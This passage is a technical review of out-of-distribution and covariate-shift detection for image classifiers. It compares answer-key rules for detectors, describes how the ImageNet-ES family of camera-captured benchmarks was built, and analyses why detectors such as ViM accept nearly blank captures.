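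Gokhale and colleagues trained a classifier on one domain and tested whether detectors flagged images from others. On PACS, the classifier learned from photographs, and the detectors had to flag paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. The study also used two other image collections, one of household objects and one of coloured digits. Averaged over the new domains, every detector's AUROC was between 56% and 64% on all three collections. With thresholds set to flag 5% of familiar images, MSP flagged only 8 to 10% of the shifted ones. Its AUROC on cartoons was 42%, so the classifier tended to be more confident about cartoons than about the photographs it had trained on.

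Gokhale and colleagues' own method blends the test image with training images, which make up at most 20% of the mixture, and measures how well the original prediction holds up. It beat MSP on all three collections, but by less than two points. They describe the newer detectors as much worse than MSP, but their results show smaller gaps. Energy ties with MSP on PACS and trails it by about two points on the household objects.

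These results are weak because most of the scores measure the classifier's confidence in its answer, which can be high even for a cartoon horse. A score aimed at style may do much better. Yang, Zhou and Liu's first-layer statistics are one such score, though their near-perfect results came from distinguishing MNIST digits from entirely different kinds of pictures.

*Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Heng and Soh, 2025) introduces ImageNet-CS, a benchmark that combines six covariate-shifted datasets derived from ImageNet and requires the detector to flag the shifted images as OOD. CLIP with zero-shot detection techniques detected the shifts better than traditional supervised methods did. This is a little surprising, since CLIP's training data already covers many styles, including sketches.

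Other work treats the flag as a check on equipment or surroundings. Viviers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, train a generative model to recognise corrupted images, partly to make imaging systems more faithful. For self-driving cars, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a single monitor for both new objects and new lighting. The monitor models the distribution of the training images' features and scores a new image by the density of that distribution at the image's own features. It is designed to raise the same kind of alarm for a new object, such as a cheetah, as for a familiar object in new conditions, such as a leopard seen in infrared.

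### Accept what the classifier gets right

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, reject both blanket policies. The purpose of a detector, in their view, is to stop the classifier from giving wrong answers, so the correct decision about an image depends on the classifier behind the detector. Let f(x) be the class that the classifier predicts and y the true class. Each test image then gets a label z:

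z = +1 (accept) if f(x) = y

z = −1 (reject) if f(x) ≠ y

The detector should always reject a cheetah (−1), because the Big Five classifier has no cheetah class. It should accept an infrared leopard (+1) if the classifier labels it a leopard and reject it if the classifier labels it a lion. The same rule applies to images taken under familiar conditions, so the detector should also reject a misclassified daylight leopard. Averly and Chao therefore set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified in-distribution (ID) images, instead of 95% of all ID images.

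A detector should accept every shifted image if the classifier gets every known class right under all conditions, and flag every shifted image if the classifier is perfect under familiar conditions but always wrong under new ones. Real classifiers fall between these extremes, as Averly and Chao show for renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches of ImageNet classes. In the table, "accepted" is the share of images that MSP accepts at the usual 95% threshold.

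| Classifier | Renditions: correct | Renditions: accepted | Sketches: correct | Sketches: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36% | 72% | 24% | 66% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 61% | 92% | 36% | 78% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 78% | 94% | 48% | 84% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 88% | 96% | 60% | 87% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 classifies only 24% of the sketches correctly, but MSP accepts 66% of them, so at least 42% of all sketches are both misclassified and accepted. The largest CLIP model classifies 88% of the renditions correctly, so a detector that flagged every rendition would reject all of those correct answers. The table also qualifies Heng and Soh's finding that CLIP is better at detecting shift. MSP accepts more shifted images as CLIP models get better at recognising them, so CLIP's advantage must depend on which score one computes from it or on the choice of shifts.

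Averly and Chao compared five detectors on six classifiers. MSP was the best at catching misclassified ordinary photographs with all six, and generally the best at separating right answers from wrong ones on shifted images. This makes sense because training raises a classifier's confidence on examples it gets right. No detector was consistently the best on unknown classes.

They also report that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the better a detector picks out its correct answers. Part of that trend comes from their measure, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that are correctly classified) and recall (the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepts). A detector that accepted every image would score 53% if the classifier got 36% of them right, and 94% if it got 88% right.

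Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky scored their detectors both ways and found that the ranking changed. On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit leads MSP by 80.5% to 79.8% when the detector has to accept every known image, but MSP leads by 86.9% to 84.1% when it has to accept only the correctly classified ones. The two detectors rank the unknown images almost identically. Max-Logit's small lead in the first case came from giving higher scores to known images that the classifier had got wrong, which a detector meant to catch errors should not do.

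Changing which images a detector should accept affects its score more when the known images are shifted. On sketches, MSP's AUROC rises from 46% to 77% when the detector has to accept only the images that the network classified correctly. Much of its apparent failure to recognise familiar classes therefore comes from rejecting images that the network misclassified.

### One detector under three answer keys

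Suppose an infrared camera takes 1,000 pictures of Big Five animals. The classifier gets 600 right. The detector rejects 350, including 280 that the classifier got wrong.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector accepts | 530 | 120 | 650 |
| Detector rejects | 70 | 280 | 350 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Under the full-spectrum rule, all 350 rejections are mistakes, so the error is 35%. If the detector should flag every infrared picture, the 650 acceptances are mistakes, and the error is 65%. Under the model-specific rule, the detector makes a mistake when it rejects a picture the model classified correctly, which happened 70 times, or accepts one the model misclassified, which happened 120 times, so the error is 19%.

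The same sum is possible with real detectors. Averly and Chao report how many correct and how many incorrect images each detector accepts. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, those rates imply the following errors:

| Detector | Accept all | Flag all | Accept only correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 28% | 72% | 46% |
| MSP | 47% | 53% | 27% |
| Max-Logit | 78% | 22% | 21% |
| Energy | 81% | 19% | 22% |

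A different detector scores best under each key, although Max-Logit barely beats Energy in the last column. GradNorm does well in the "accept all" column mainly because it accepts most inputs, including 64% of the misclassified renditions. These columns leave out the unknown classes, which a full-spectrum test would include to expose detectors that accept too much.

Under the model-specific rule, the best detector still depends on the metric. MSP has a higher F1 than Max-Logit (70% against 64%), but Max-Logit makes fewer errors overall. The network misclassifies 64% of these renditions, so rejecting an image is usually correct, and rejecting all of them would give an error rate of only 36%. F1 doesn't directly count correct rejections, and MSP scores higher on it because it accepts 86% of the correctly classified images, while Max-Logit accepts 51%.

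### Where each rule breaks down

The full-spectrum rule counts rejecting a known object as an error, even when nobody could identify it in the picture. If the flash fails and a leopard appears only as a dark smear, the correct answer is still "accept" because the image's folder is labelled "leopard". In the worked example, 280 of the 350 rejections counted as errors protected the user from a wrong answer. The digits benchmark probably has this problem on a large scale, because house numbers make up more than half of its known images and a small network trained on clean handwriting is likely to misread many of them.

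Supporters of accepting familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions can reply that the remedy for misread digits is a better classifier, and that a detector of new classes shouldn't get credit for hiding the classifier's weaknesses. That is a fair answer for research that studies the two problems separately, but it doesn't help a ranger who has to use the current classifier.

Flagging every shifted image makes a classifier's robustness to shift useless. If the Big Five classifier were retrained to recognise 95% of infrared animals, a perfect shift detector would still withhold all of its answers on them. The rule also needs a threshold at which a change counts as a shift, and there is no natural one. On ImageNet-V2, which is about ten years newer than ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classifies 72% of the images correctly, and MSP accepts 94% of all the images, almost the same share as for ordinary photographs.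 Flagging all of these images would be hard to justify. Long and colleagues avoid setting a threshold by grading how far an image has shifted, but an operator must still choose the grade at which to flag it.

A less obvious problem with the model-specific rule is that the correct decisions change with the classifier. ImageNet-A is an extreme case because it consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so a detector for that network should reject every image. The largest CLIP model in the experiments classifies 71% of them correctly, and a detector for that model should accept those 71%. We can therefore infer little about a detector's error on one of these models from its error on the other.

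Improving the classifier can even make the detector look worse. In the infrared example, a separate monitor might accept or reject pictures without using the classifier. Suppose a new classifier gets 800 pictures right instead of 600 by correcting half of the wrong answers in each row of the table. The monitor still rejects the same 350 pictures, but the classifier is now right on 210 of them, and it is wrong on 60 of the pictures the monitor accepts. The monitor's error rises from 19% to 27%, even though the user receives half as many wrong answers as before.

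The classifier can also be right by luck. With five classes, a classifier that has learned nothing about infrared will still label some leopards correctly, and the rule tells the detector to accept those. The rule also tells it to reject both cheetahs, which are a new species, and lions that the classifier mislabels, so a good score doesn't show that a detector can find new species.

### Matching the rule to the job

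The full-spectrum rule is right for a biologist looking for species that the classifier doesn't know, because reviewing infrared photos of known species, such as leopards, would only waste time. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky similarly defend detecting new classes because people who collect data and systems that keep learning both need it. The full-spectrum rule also suits published comparisons across many classifiers, because the correct answers are the same for every classifier. Benchmark makers should remove pictures that people can't identify, or report them separately.

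Flagging changed conditions makes more sense for maintenance. A technician wants to know that a lens has fogged up, or that a hospital has bought a new scanner, whether or not the classifier has started to make mistakes. The technician also doesn't need a verdict on each picture, so the poor AUROCs above are less discouraging. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 61% means that shifted images score about 0.4 standard deviations lower on average. That gap is too small to be useful for a single image, but the average of 100 independent images has a tenth of the spread, so the same gap becomes four standard deviations and is easy to notice. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, so 100 of their pictures carry less information than 100 independent ones, but a week of pictures would probably be enough.

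A technician can't tell from a change in conditions whether accuracy has dropped. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) therefore monitor a model that reads tissue images by examining input shifts and changes in its predictions separately, without using labels.

The model-specific rule suits the last check before a system acts. The farm device with the buzzer has one classifier, and its owner cares whether that classifier is right about the animal at the fence. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) shares this aim, using language and vision-language models to detect an image classifier's failures. The owner should also weigh the two kinds of mistake by how serious they are, because the 19% in the example counts them equally. If a missed elephant is as bad as 20 unnecessary reviews, the 120 wrong answers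 outweigh the 70 withheld ones by about 34 to one, and the threshold should be higher.

Photographs taken under real changes in light and camera settings have made the dispute more pressing. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), which introduced the camera-captured dataset ImageNet-ES, reports that existing detectors do not handle its shifts well and calls for reconsidering the definition of OOD. Benchmark makers can leave much of the choice to readers by publishing, for each classifier and condition, how many right and wrong answers the detector accepted and rejected. Those four counts are enough to calculate the error on known classes under all three rules.

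## How are camera-captured benchmarks made?

To make a camera-captured benchmark, researchers change the lighting and camera settings before they take a picture. ImageNet-C instead alters the pixels of finished photographs. The order matters because a camera discards some of the information in the light when it takes the picture.

### From light to image file

Light from a scene passes through the lens and lands on the sensor, a grid of millions of small light meters. Each one turns light into an electrical signal, which the camera records as a number. According to *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021), these raw numbers rise in proportion to the light, although heat in the sensor can produce a small reading even in darkness. A separate chip then turns the raw numbers into a picture. In the usual process, according to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*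 (2017), the chip reduces noise, fills in missing colours (each pixel measures only red, green or blue), adjusts the colours to the manufacturer's taste, compresses the range between dark and bright, and saves the result, usually as a JPEG.

Besides the light in the scene, L, three settings determine how bright the raw picture is:

brightness ∝ L × t × ISO / N²

The shutter speed t is how long the sensor collects light. A long exposure brightens the picture but blurs anything that moves. The aperture is the opening in the lens, and its f-number N is the focal length divided by the width of the opening, so a larger number means a smaller opening. A wide opening lets in more light but reduces the depth of field, the range of distances that look sharp. ISO sets how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. Raising it brightens both the picture and the noise without adding light.

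Different settings can therefore give equally bright pictures, which photographers call exposure equivalence. These three combinations would do so for a leopard walking past a camera:

| Settings | Light collected | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 400, 1/60 s, f/8 | 1 | Some motion blur |
| ISO 400, 1/15 s, f/16 | 1 | Four times as much motion blur, sharper background |
| ISO 1600, 1/240 s, f/8 | 1/4 | Little motion blur, more noise |

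In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) read the camera settings stored in the image files of 13 common datasets and found that 50–80% of the pictures were taken in automatic modes, where the camera chooses the settings. They infer that most of the pictures are well exposed. The estimate is rough because few files keep this information (about 4% in ImageNet), but it suggests that classifiers are seldom trained on badly exposed pictures.

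### What editing cannot restore

Suppose a pixel on the sensor can record at most 10,000 units of light, and two patches of a leopard's coat in bright sun send it 12,000 and 15,000 units. The camera records 10,000 for both. Darkening the file later turns both patches the same shade of grey and doesn't recover the difference between them. At half the exposure, the camera would have recorded 6,000 and 7,500.

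Too little light causes a different loss, because photons arrive at random moments and a pixel that should receive n of them typically receives about √n too many or too few. In a picture with 10,000 photons per pixel the error is 1%, and in one with 100 it is 10%. If a spot on the leopard's coat is 10% darker than the fur around it, the first picture shows it clearly, but noise mostly hides it in the second. Multiplying the second picture by 100 in software makes it as bright as the first, but the error grows by the same factor and is still 10%. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise but smears the spots. Software trained on other photographs can paint in plausible spots, but they would be a guess based on leopards in general.

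Information theory gives the general rule. Let S be the scene, C the captured image and E an edited version made from C alone. Then

I(S; E) ≤ I(S; C)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No edit can tell us more about the scene than the capture did. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* makes the same point about the camera's own processing, whose results are "fundamentally bounded" by the sensor's signal. Editing can still help a classifier, for instance by making a dim picture look more like its training images, as long as the sensor recorded the relevant detail.

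### Earlier photographs taken to a plan

Researchers had already staged photographs to test classifiers. The best-known set, ObjectNet, has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Paid online workers photographed objects with a phone app, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. This avoided some of ImageNet's biases, though *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, notes that the set has biases of its own.

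Other teams photographed objects in laboratories. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object* (2015) describes toys photographed on a turntable at eight rotations, from 11 camera angles, under five lighting conditions and with three focus values, which gives 1,320 pictures of each toy per background. *OOWL500* (2021) argues for collecting images in the lab again so that researchers can control pose, distance and lighting, and proposes using drones to make this affordable.

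These projects mainly varied the view of an object. A few others varied exposure on a small scale. Kotseruba and Tsotsos mention one that photographed five objects with 64 camera configurations at seven light levels.

### ImageNet-ES: photographing a television

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-ES*, applied this approach to 2,000 pictures from 200 classes. They built a dark room called ES-Studio, short for "Environment and camera Sensor perturbation Studio", and photographed the pictures on a television there. They wanted other researchers to be able to reproduce the collection. They also wanted to change the light and camera settings without changing the composition, which is difficult with a live subject such as a lion, because it will probably move between a photograph at noon and one at dusk.

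The room measures 1.5 by 1.5 by 2 metres, with blackout fabric on all sides. A Canon EOS RP camera faces a 55-inch television from one metre away, and two ceiling lamps hang midway between them. A computer controls the television, the lamps and the camera, so nobody has to enter the room and risk nudging the tripod or letting in light.

The source pictures come from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The team randomly drew ten pictures per class from the dataset's validation images, five for a new validation set and five for a test set, so each set has 1,000 pictures. Tiny-ImageNet stores its pictures at 64 × 64 pixels, so the team displayed the larger ImageNet originals.

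The computer shows a picture, and the camera photographs it with the lamps on and again with the lamps off. In each lighting condition the camera takes five shots with automatic exposure, because its choice of settings can vary from shot to shot. It then works through a grid of manual settings:

| | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | 200, 800, 3,200, 12,800 | 250, 2,000, 16,000 |
| Shutter speed (s) | 0.4, 1/20, 1/160, 1/1250 | 1/4, 1/60, 1/1000 |
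| Aperture | f/5, f/9, f/13, f/20 | f/5, f/9, f/16 |
| Manual combinations | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| Manual images | 1,000 × 2 × 64 = 128,000 | 1,000 × 2 × 27 = 54,000 |
| Automatic images | 1,000 × 2 × 5 = 10,000 | 1,000 × 2 × 5 = 10,000 |
| Total | 138,000 | 64,000 |

The two totals add up to 202,000 images. No combination of settings appears in both grids, so a method tuned on the validation set is tested on new ones. The paper's supplement gives the second validation aperture as f/8 instead of f/9. The team left out exposures longer than a second because they are rare in practice. The computer paused for one second between settings, seven between lighting conditions and ten between pictures, which added up to about 60 hours.

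Each photograph shows the television as well as the picture on it. To find where to crop, the team photographed one easily recognised reference image and recorded its corner, width and height in the photograph. From these measurements and the relative sizes of the other pictures, they calculated where each one would appear. Three reviewers then checked a composite of all the shots of each source picture for bad crops, missing images and wrong labels. If any reviewer noticed a problem, the team corrected it, sometimes by retaking the photographs.

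Anyone can download and reuse the images, but repeating the collection is harder. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* specifies the equipment and every setting, but its repository still lists the collection software as something that "will be updated".

### What a television leaves out

A television gives off its own light, and a lamp shining on it can't change the shadows in the displayed photograph the way the moving sun changes the shadows on a real lion's face. The ImageNet-ES paper acknowledges this limit and suggests real objects or printed photographs as more realistic replacements.

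Photographing a screen also largely removes two of the three side effects of changing the exposure, motion blur and changes in depth of field. Nothing on the screen moves while the shutter is open, whereas a real animal walking at one metre per second would cover 40 centimetres during the longest exposure in the grid. The whole screen is at nearly the same distance from the lens, so changing the aperture barely affects which parts of the picture are sharp. The remaining differences are mainly in brightness and noise, along with any autofocus errors.

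Every source picture was originally taken with another camera, so it already has noise, colour adjustments and JPEG compression before the Canon adds a second round of processing. If the first camera recorded a bright sky as plain white, the Canon in ES-Studio can only photograph a plain white patch.

All the images come from one camera model. The team notes that another camera could produce different images at the same settings, which matters for a ranger whose camera trap has a much smaller sensor.

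Some camera settings make the picture unidentifiable. The brightest combination in the test grid (ISO 16,000, 1/4 s, f/5) is about 164,000 times as bright as the darkest (ISO 250, 1/1000 s, f/16), a ratio of 64 × 250 × 10.24. Many images near the two ends are almost white or almost black, and an ordinary classifier does little better than guess on them. When the team used validation images to train a classifier, they dropped the settings with an average LPIPS above 0.8. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images are, and 0 means that they are identical. The test set keeps all its settings, including those that produce the unidentifiable pictures on which the full-spectrum rule fails.

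Kotseruba and Tsotsos avoided several of these problems in SNAP by photographing real objects, such as cups, ties and keyboards, on a table. They discarded any shot in which more than 95% of the pixels were pure black or pure white. But they had to arrange each scene by hand, and one pass through the camera settings took 40 to 60 minutes. Photographing all 100 scenes at two light levels would have taken roughly 130 to 200 hours, and the scenes cover only ten classes. They also chose stationary objects, so SNAP has no motion blur either.

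### ImageNet-ES Diverse: paper in place of the screen

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) followed the suggestion to use printed photographs. Their method, Lens, takes several shots of a scene and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. They wanted to test it on objects that only reflect light.

The team printed the 1,000 test pictures from ImageNet-ES on A4 sheets of PVC, a plastic that resists glare and creasing. They tried three print resolutions and chose the highest, 600 dots per inch. They fixed each sheet to a magnetic board with six magnets, 28 centimetres from the same model of camera. To crop the images, they drew a box around the picture in one shot of each sheet and reused it for the sheet's other shots. Five people checked the results.

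There are six lighting settings, which differ in how strongly the left and right lamps shine. The team dropped the setting with both lamps off because a printed picture in a dark room comes out black. The manual grid is the one from the ImageNet-ES test set, again with five automatic shots:

1,000 pictures × 6 lighting settings × (27 + 5) shots = 192,000 images

The 2025 release was for testing only. The benchmark now also includes validation images under 384 conditions, which pair each of six lighting settings with each of the 64 manual combinations in the older validation grid.

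Printing makes the lamps matter far more, but it introduces new variables, such as print size. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tried to recreate the set-up and found that the published description doesn't fully specify how the digital pictures were converted to prints. If each pixel becomes one printed dot at 600 dots per inch, a picture 500 pixels wide is only about two centimetres across. They printed 20 of the pictures this way and again at a width of 13 centimetres. With the same camera, lens setting and lamps, average classification accuracy under automatic exposure was 54% for the small prints and 86% for the large ones.

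The original captures of those 20 pictures are darker and blurrier than either version, and accuracy on them was 28%. Yuan and colleagues used a different camera and could not match the original lighting, so they cannot say how much of this gap comes from the printing. The sample is also small. But print size alone changed accuracy by 32 points, so some of the difficulty of ImageNet-ES Diverse may have little to do with light or exposure. This also complicates comparisons with ImageNet-ES, because the screen and the sheets differ in size and distance as well as in how they reflect light.

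### ImageNet-sES: learning to imitate the captures

Both sets took a great deal of work to make, and a researcher with other pictures would have to repeat it. In *ImageNet-sES* (2026), Kim, Baek and Kim therefore trained software to imitate the camera. For each of the 128 validation conditions in ImageNet-ES (64 manual settings under each of two lighting conditions), they used 200 source pictures, one per class, and the real capture of each.

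They used CycleGAN, an existing method for translating one style of image into another. One network, G, turns an ordinary picture x into an imitation capture, and a second, F, turns a capture y back into an ordinary picture. Two further networks try to tell the imitations from real examples, which pushes G and F to make them more convincing. Training also penalises changes that the other network can't undo:

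cycle loss = ‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖

This term keeps G from changing the object in a picture while it adjusts the exposure. Kim and colleagues trained a separate pair of translators for each of the 128 conditions and applied them to the other 800 validation pictures, which gave 800 × 128 = 102,400 simulated images. Training the translators still required 200 × 128 = 25,600 real captures.

Real captures of the same 800 pictures already existed, so Kim and colleagues could compare the simulation with them directly. One measure was FID, which summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its images' features in a neural network:

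FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The simulated and real sets scored about 10.6, where identical collections would score 0. Kim and colleagues describe this as a close match, but they pooled all 128 conditions, so the score could miss some errors within a single condition. LPIPS is stricter because it compares each simulated image with the real capture of the same picture under the same condition. It averaged 0.23, and most conditions scored below 0.3. Measuring LPIPS between two real captures taken with identical settings would show how much of the 0.23 is ordinary variation between shots.

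A third measure, which compares textures through the correlations between a network's features, was close to zero under all conditions. Kim and colleagues also plotted the features of four pictures from one class on a two-dimensional map. The centre of the real captures was four to six times closer to the centre of the simulated images than to the centre of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Such maps distort distances, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Adding simulated captures to a classifier's training images improved its accuracy on real captures by 5.1 points, while adding real captures improved it by 5.8 points. For the more varied ImageNet-ES Diverse, the gains were 3.7 and 5.3 points.

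Kim and colleagues report two common faults: unwanted colour shifts and changes that are weaker than in the real captures. The cycle loss probably contributes to the weaker changes, because it is lower when F can recover the original from G's image, and a badly overexposed capture has lost the information needed to do that. Training therefore pushes G to leave traces of the lion in a picture that should be almost blank, which could make the simulated images easier to recognise than real ones at the extreme settings.

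The translators also work on finished pictures and do not model the sensor's raw signal. They can restyle photographs from other collections without new captures. Kim and colleagues tried this on street scenes but judged the results only by eye. The translators make a street scene look like a still picture shown on a television and photographed with one model of Canon camera.

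## What do camera captures reveal about detectors?

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, which introduced ImageNet-ES, uses it to compare MSP with four newer detectors (ODIN, ReAct, ASH and ViM), each of which had beaten MSP on standard benchmarks. On the camera captures, ViM and ASH did worse than MSP, and ViM gave high scores to some of the least recognisable pictures in the set.

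### How the four newer detectors compute a score

All four use a classifier that somebody has already trained, and they leave its weights alone.

ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, adds two steps to MSP. It divides the logits by a temperature T, which can be as high as 1,000, before applying the softmax. As with MCM at τ = 1, the score then depends mainly on how far the top logit exceeds the average one. ODIN also changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability S(x; T):

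x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

ODIN tends to widen the gap between the scores of known and unknown images by raising those of known images more. In one test on small photographs, it cut FPR95 from 35% to 4%.

ReAct and ASH edit the features before the last layer turns them into logits. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, cap each activation h at a value c, for example the value that 90% of the activations on known images fall below:

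h̄ = min(h, c)

ReAct's cap limits the influence of a few very large activations. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) instead remove the smallest activations, up to about 90% of them. Their method, ASH, then enlarges the remaining activations or sets them all to one value. Both methods usually then compute Energy from the new logits. Djurisic and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 67% for MSP, 31% for ReAct and 23% for ASH, using a ResNet-50 and four standard sets of unknown images.

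*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem, which is that logits lose some of the information in a network's features. A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features for each image but only 1,000 logits, so some changes in the features don't affect any logit. ViM recovers part of this information by learning from the training images which combinations of features are normal.

The method first shifts the feature space so that its origin is a point where every logit is zero. It then puts the training images' features in a matrix X and finds the D eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions along which the features extend furthest, and they span the principal space. The residual r(x) is the part of a new image's features that lies outside that space. If the training images were points in a room and nearly all of them lay close to the floor, the floor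 would be the principal space and the residual would be a new point's height above it. A long residual means that the image combines features in a way that training images seldom do.

To compare the residual with the logits, Wang and colleagues multiply its length by a constant, which they compute from a sample of training images:

α = (sum of the top logits) / (sum of the residual lengths)

The product α‖r(x)‖ serves as the logit of an invented extra class, "unknown", and the softmax probability of that class is the original ViM score. It is high for unknown images. With the sign turned round, and in a simpler form that ranks images identically, the score is

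S_ViM(x) = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − α‖r(x)‖

The first term is Energy, so ViM is Energy minus a penalty for unusual features.

### Results on 54 light and camera settings

The main classifier in the ImageNet-ES experiments was EfficientNet-B0, a small network with about five million parameters. The team refitted its last layer to the 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes, on which it reached 86% accuracy. They plotted the detectors' scores for three groups of images: original pictures of known classes, surface patterns from Textures, and camera captures of known classes. Scores for the originals and the textures were clearly separated. Scores for the captures spread across the whole range between and around them, so a rule that accepts or rejects all captures produces many errors whichever detector is used.

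A wide spread of scores can be appropriate, because EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the test captures ranged from 84% at the best setting to 0.4% at the worst. A detector meant to catch wrong answers should give higher scores to the pictures that the classifier gets right. When the team split the captures into right and wrong answers, MSP separated the two groups fairly well, but ViM's scores for them overlapped heavily.

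They next compared the classifier's accuracy with the average detection score on the 1,000 pictures from each of the 54 test conditions (27 manual settings, each with the lamps on and off). Under the model-specific rule, by which a detector should accept only correctly classified pictures, the average score should rise with accuracy. It did for MSP and ODIN. The relationship was weaker for ReAct, ASH and ViM, and ViM's average score rose sharply as accuracy approached zero. Accuracy is that low only at the ends of the exposure range. With the lamps on, EfficientNet-B0 classified 0.8% of the brightest captures and 0.4% of the darkest correctly, compared with the 0.5% expected from guessing.

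The team also computed an F1 score for each condition, and MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently scored higher than ViM and ASH. ViM's mistakes on the near-blank captures hardly affect F1, because if the classifier gets only four pictures in 1,000 right, F1 will be close to zero for almost any detector that accepts many of them. ViM's lower scores must therefore come largely from moderately bad exposures, where the classifier still gets many pictures right.

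The order changed when the team tested the same classifier on unknown classes, using SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. ViM did better than the other four detectors. They conclude that recent work may have improved the detection of new classes while making detectors worse at handling changed conditions, and that no method they tested is good at both.

ViM's failure on the captures is more consistent across networks than its success with unknown classes. The supplement to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* repeats the tests with a ResNet-18 and two transformer networks, and ViM and ASH again do worst on the captures. ViM detected unknown classes notably worse with the ResNet-18 than with EfficientNet-B0, and in the OpenOOD results it trailed MSP on lookalike classes with a ResNet-50.

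ASH seems to break down on the transformers because it apparently erases almost everything the network has computed about a picture, a problem that has little to do with cameras. Nearly all of its scores on these models, for known, unknown and shifted pictures alike, lie within a few hundredths of 5.30. This is the natural logarithm of 200, which is the Energy a 200-class classifier gives when all its logits are zero.

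### Why ViM accepts nearly blank pictures

The ImageNet-ES team attribute the reversal to what the two detectors respond to. ViM rejects a picture that contains many features unlike those in the training images. A new class is likely to have such features, but a dark picture of a familiar class has only familiar features in unfamiliar proportions, so ViM accepts it. MSP fails when a classifier is confidently wrong, which they think happens more often with new classes than with badly exposed pictures of known ones.

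If the explanation is right, ViM should also accept pictures with almost no features, and it often does. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several detectors on plain black, white and grey frames. With two ConvNeXt networks, ViM accepted every frame, while MSP rejected every one. But with a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, ViM accepted all the white frames, 46% of the grey ones and none of the black ones. A black frame has no more unseen content than a white one, so the picture's content can't fully explain the results, and the network's response to it also matters.

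Müller and Hein (2025) suggest in *Mahalanobis++* that that response may be a short feature vector. They studied the Mahalanobis detector, which failed on plain frames much as ViM did, and found that its score depended strongly on the length of the feature vector. Images with little variation in colour often activate the network only weakly, which makes their feature vectors short, and a short vector cannot be very far from the average of a class. Artificially shortening the feature vectors of unknown images made the detector miss more of these images, and lengthening the vectors made it catch more.

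They did not study ViM, but its formula has the same weakness. The constant α scales the residual to equal the top logit on average, so the two roughly cancel for a typical training image, and S_ViM is about −log(MSP), or 0.1 for a confidence of 0.9. If an image's features shrink towards ViM's origin, its logits and residual shrink to zero and its score approaches log K, where K is the number of classes. With 200 classes, that is 5.3, far above the typical training image's score. The image's MSP approaches 1/200, the lowest possible value.

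Here is the calculation for the Big Five classifier, with invented logits and residuals.

| Image | Logits | Energy | α‖r‖ | S_ViM | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard by day | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Unlisted animal with unusual features | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.1 | 7.0 | −2.9 | 0.91 |
| Nearly black frame | 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.22 |

In the second row, ViM separates the unlisted animal from the leopard and MSP does not, which shows why ViM can be excellent at finding new classes. In the third row, ViM scores the black frame as more familiar than the leopard. The energy score alone does not make this error, so subtracting the residual causes it.

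Short feature vectors probably explain the sharp rise near zero accuracy better than missing features do, though nobody seems to have measured how long EfficientNet-B0's feature vectors are on the captures. The team's explanation may still account for ViM's errors at moderate exposures. Müller and Hein repair the Mahalanobis detector by scaling every feature vector to length one, which improved its average result on unknown classes across 44 networks. Scaling ViM's feature vectors the same way and scoring the captures again would help separate the two explanations.

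The team's claim about MSP is also limited, because classifiers do not always have low confidence in their wrong answers under covariate shift. On Averly and Chao's sketches, for example, MSP accepted many images that the classifier got wrong. Bad exposure removes information and tends to make a classifier unsure, whereas a sketch's clear lines can make the classifier confident in a wrong answer.

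### What the captures do to CLIP

ImageNet-ES also reports accuracy for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. The larger of the two models tested, OpenCLIP-H (632 million parameters), correctly classified 94.7% of the original pictures and 79.1% of the captures taken with automatic exposure. At the best manual setting, its accuracy returned to 94.7%.

The team found the best setting by looking at the test results, which a deployed system could not do. This inflates the figure only slightly, because OpenCLIP-H scored at least 93% with eight of the 27 manual settings, whether the lamps were on or off. The table shows a few settings with the lamps on, from brightest to darkest.

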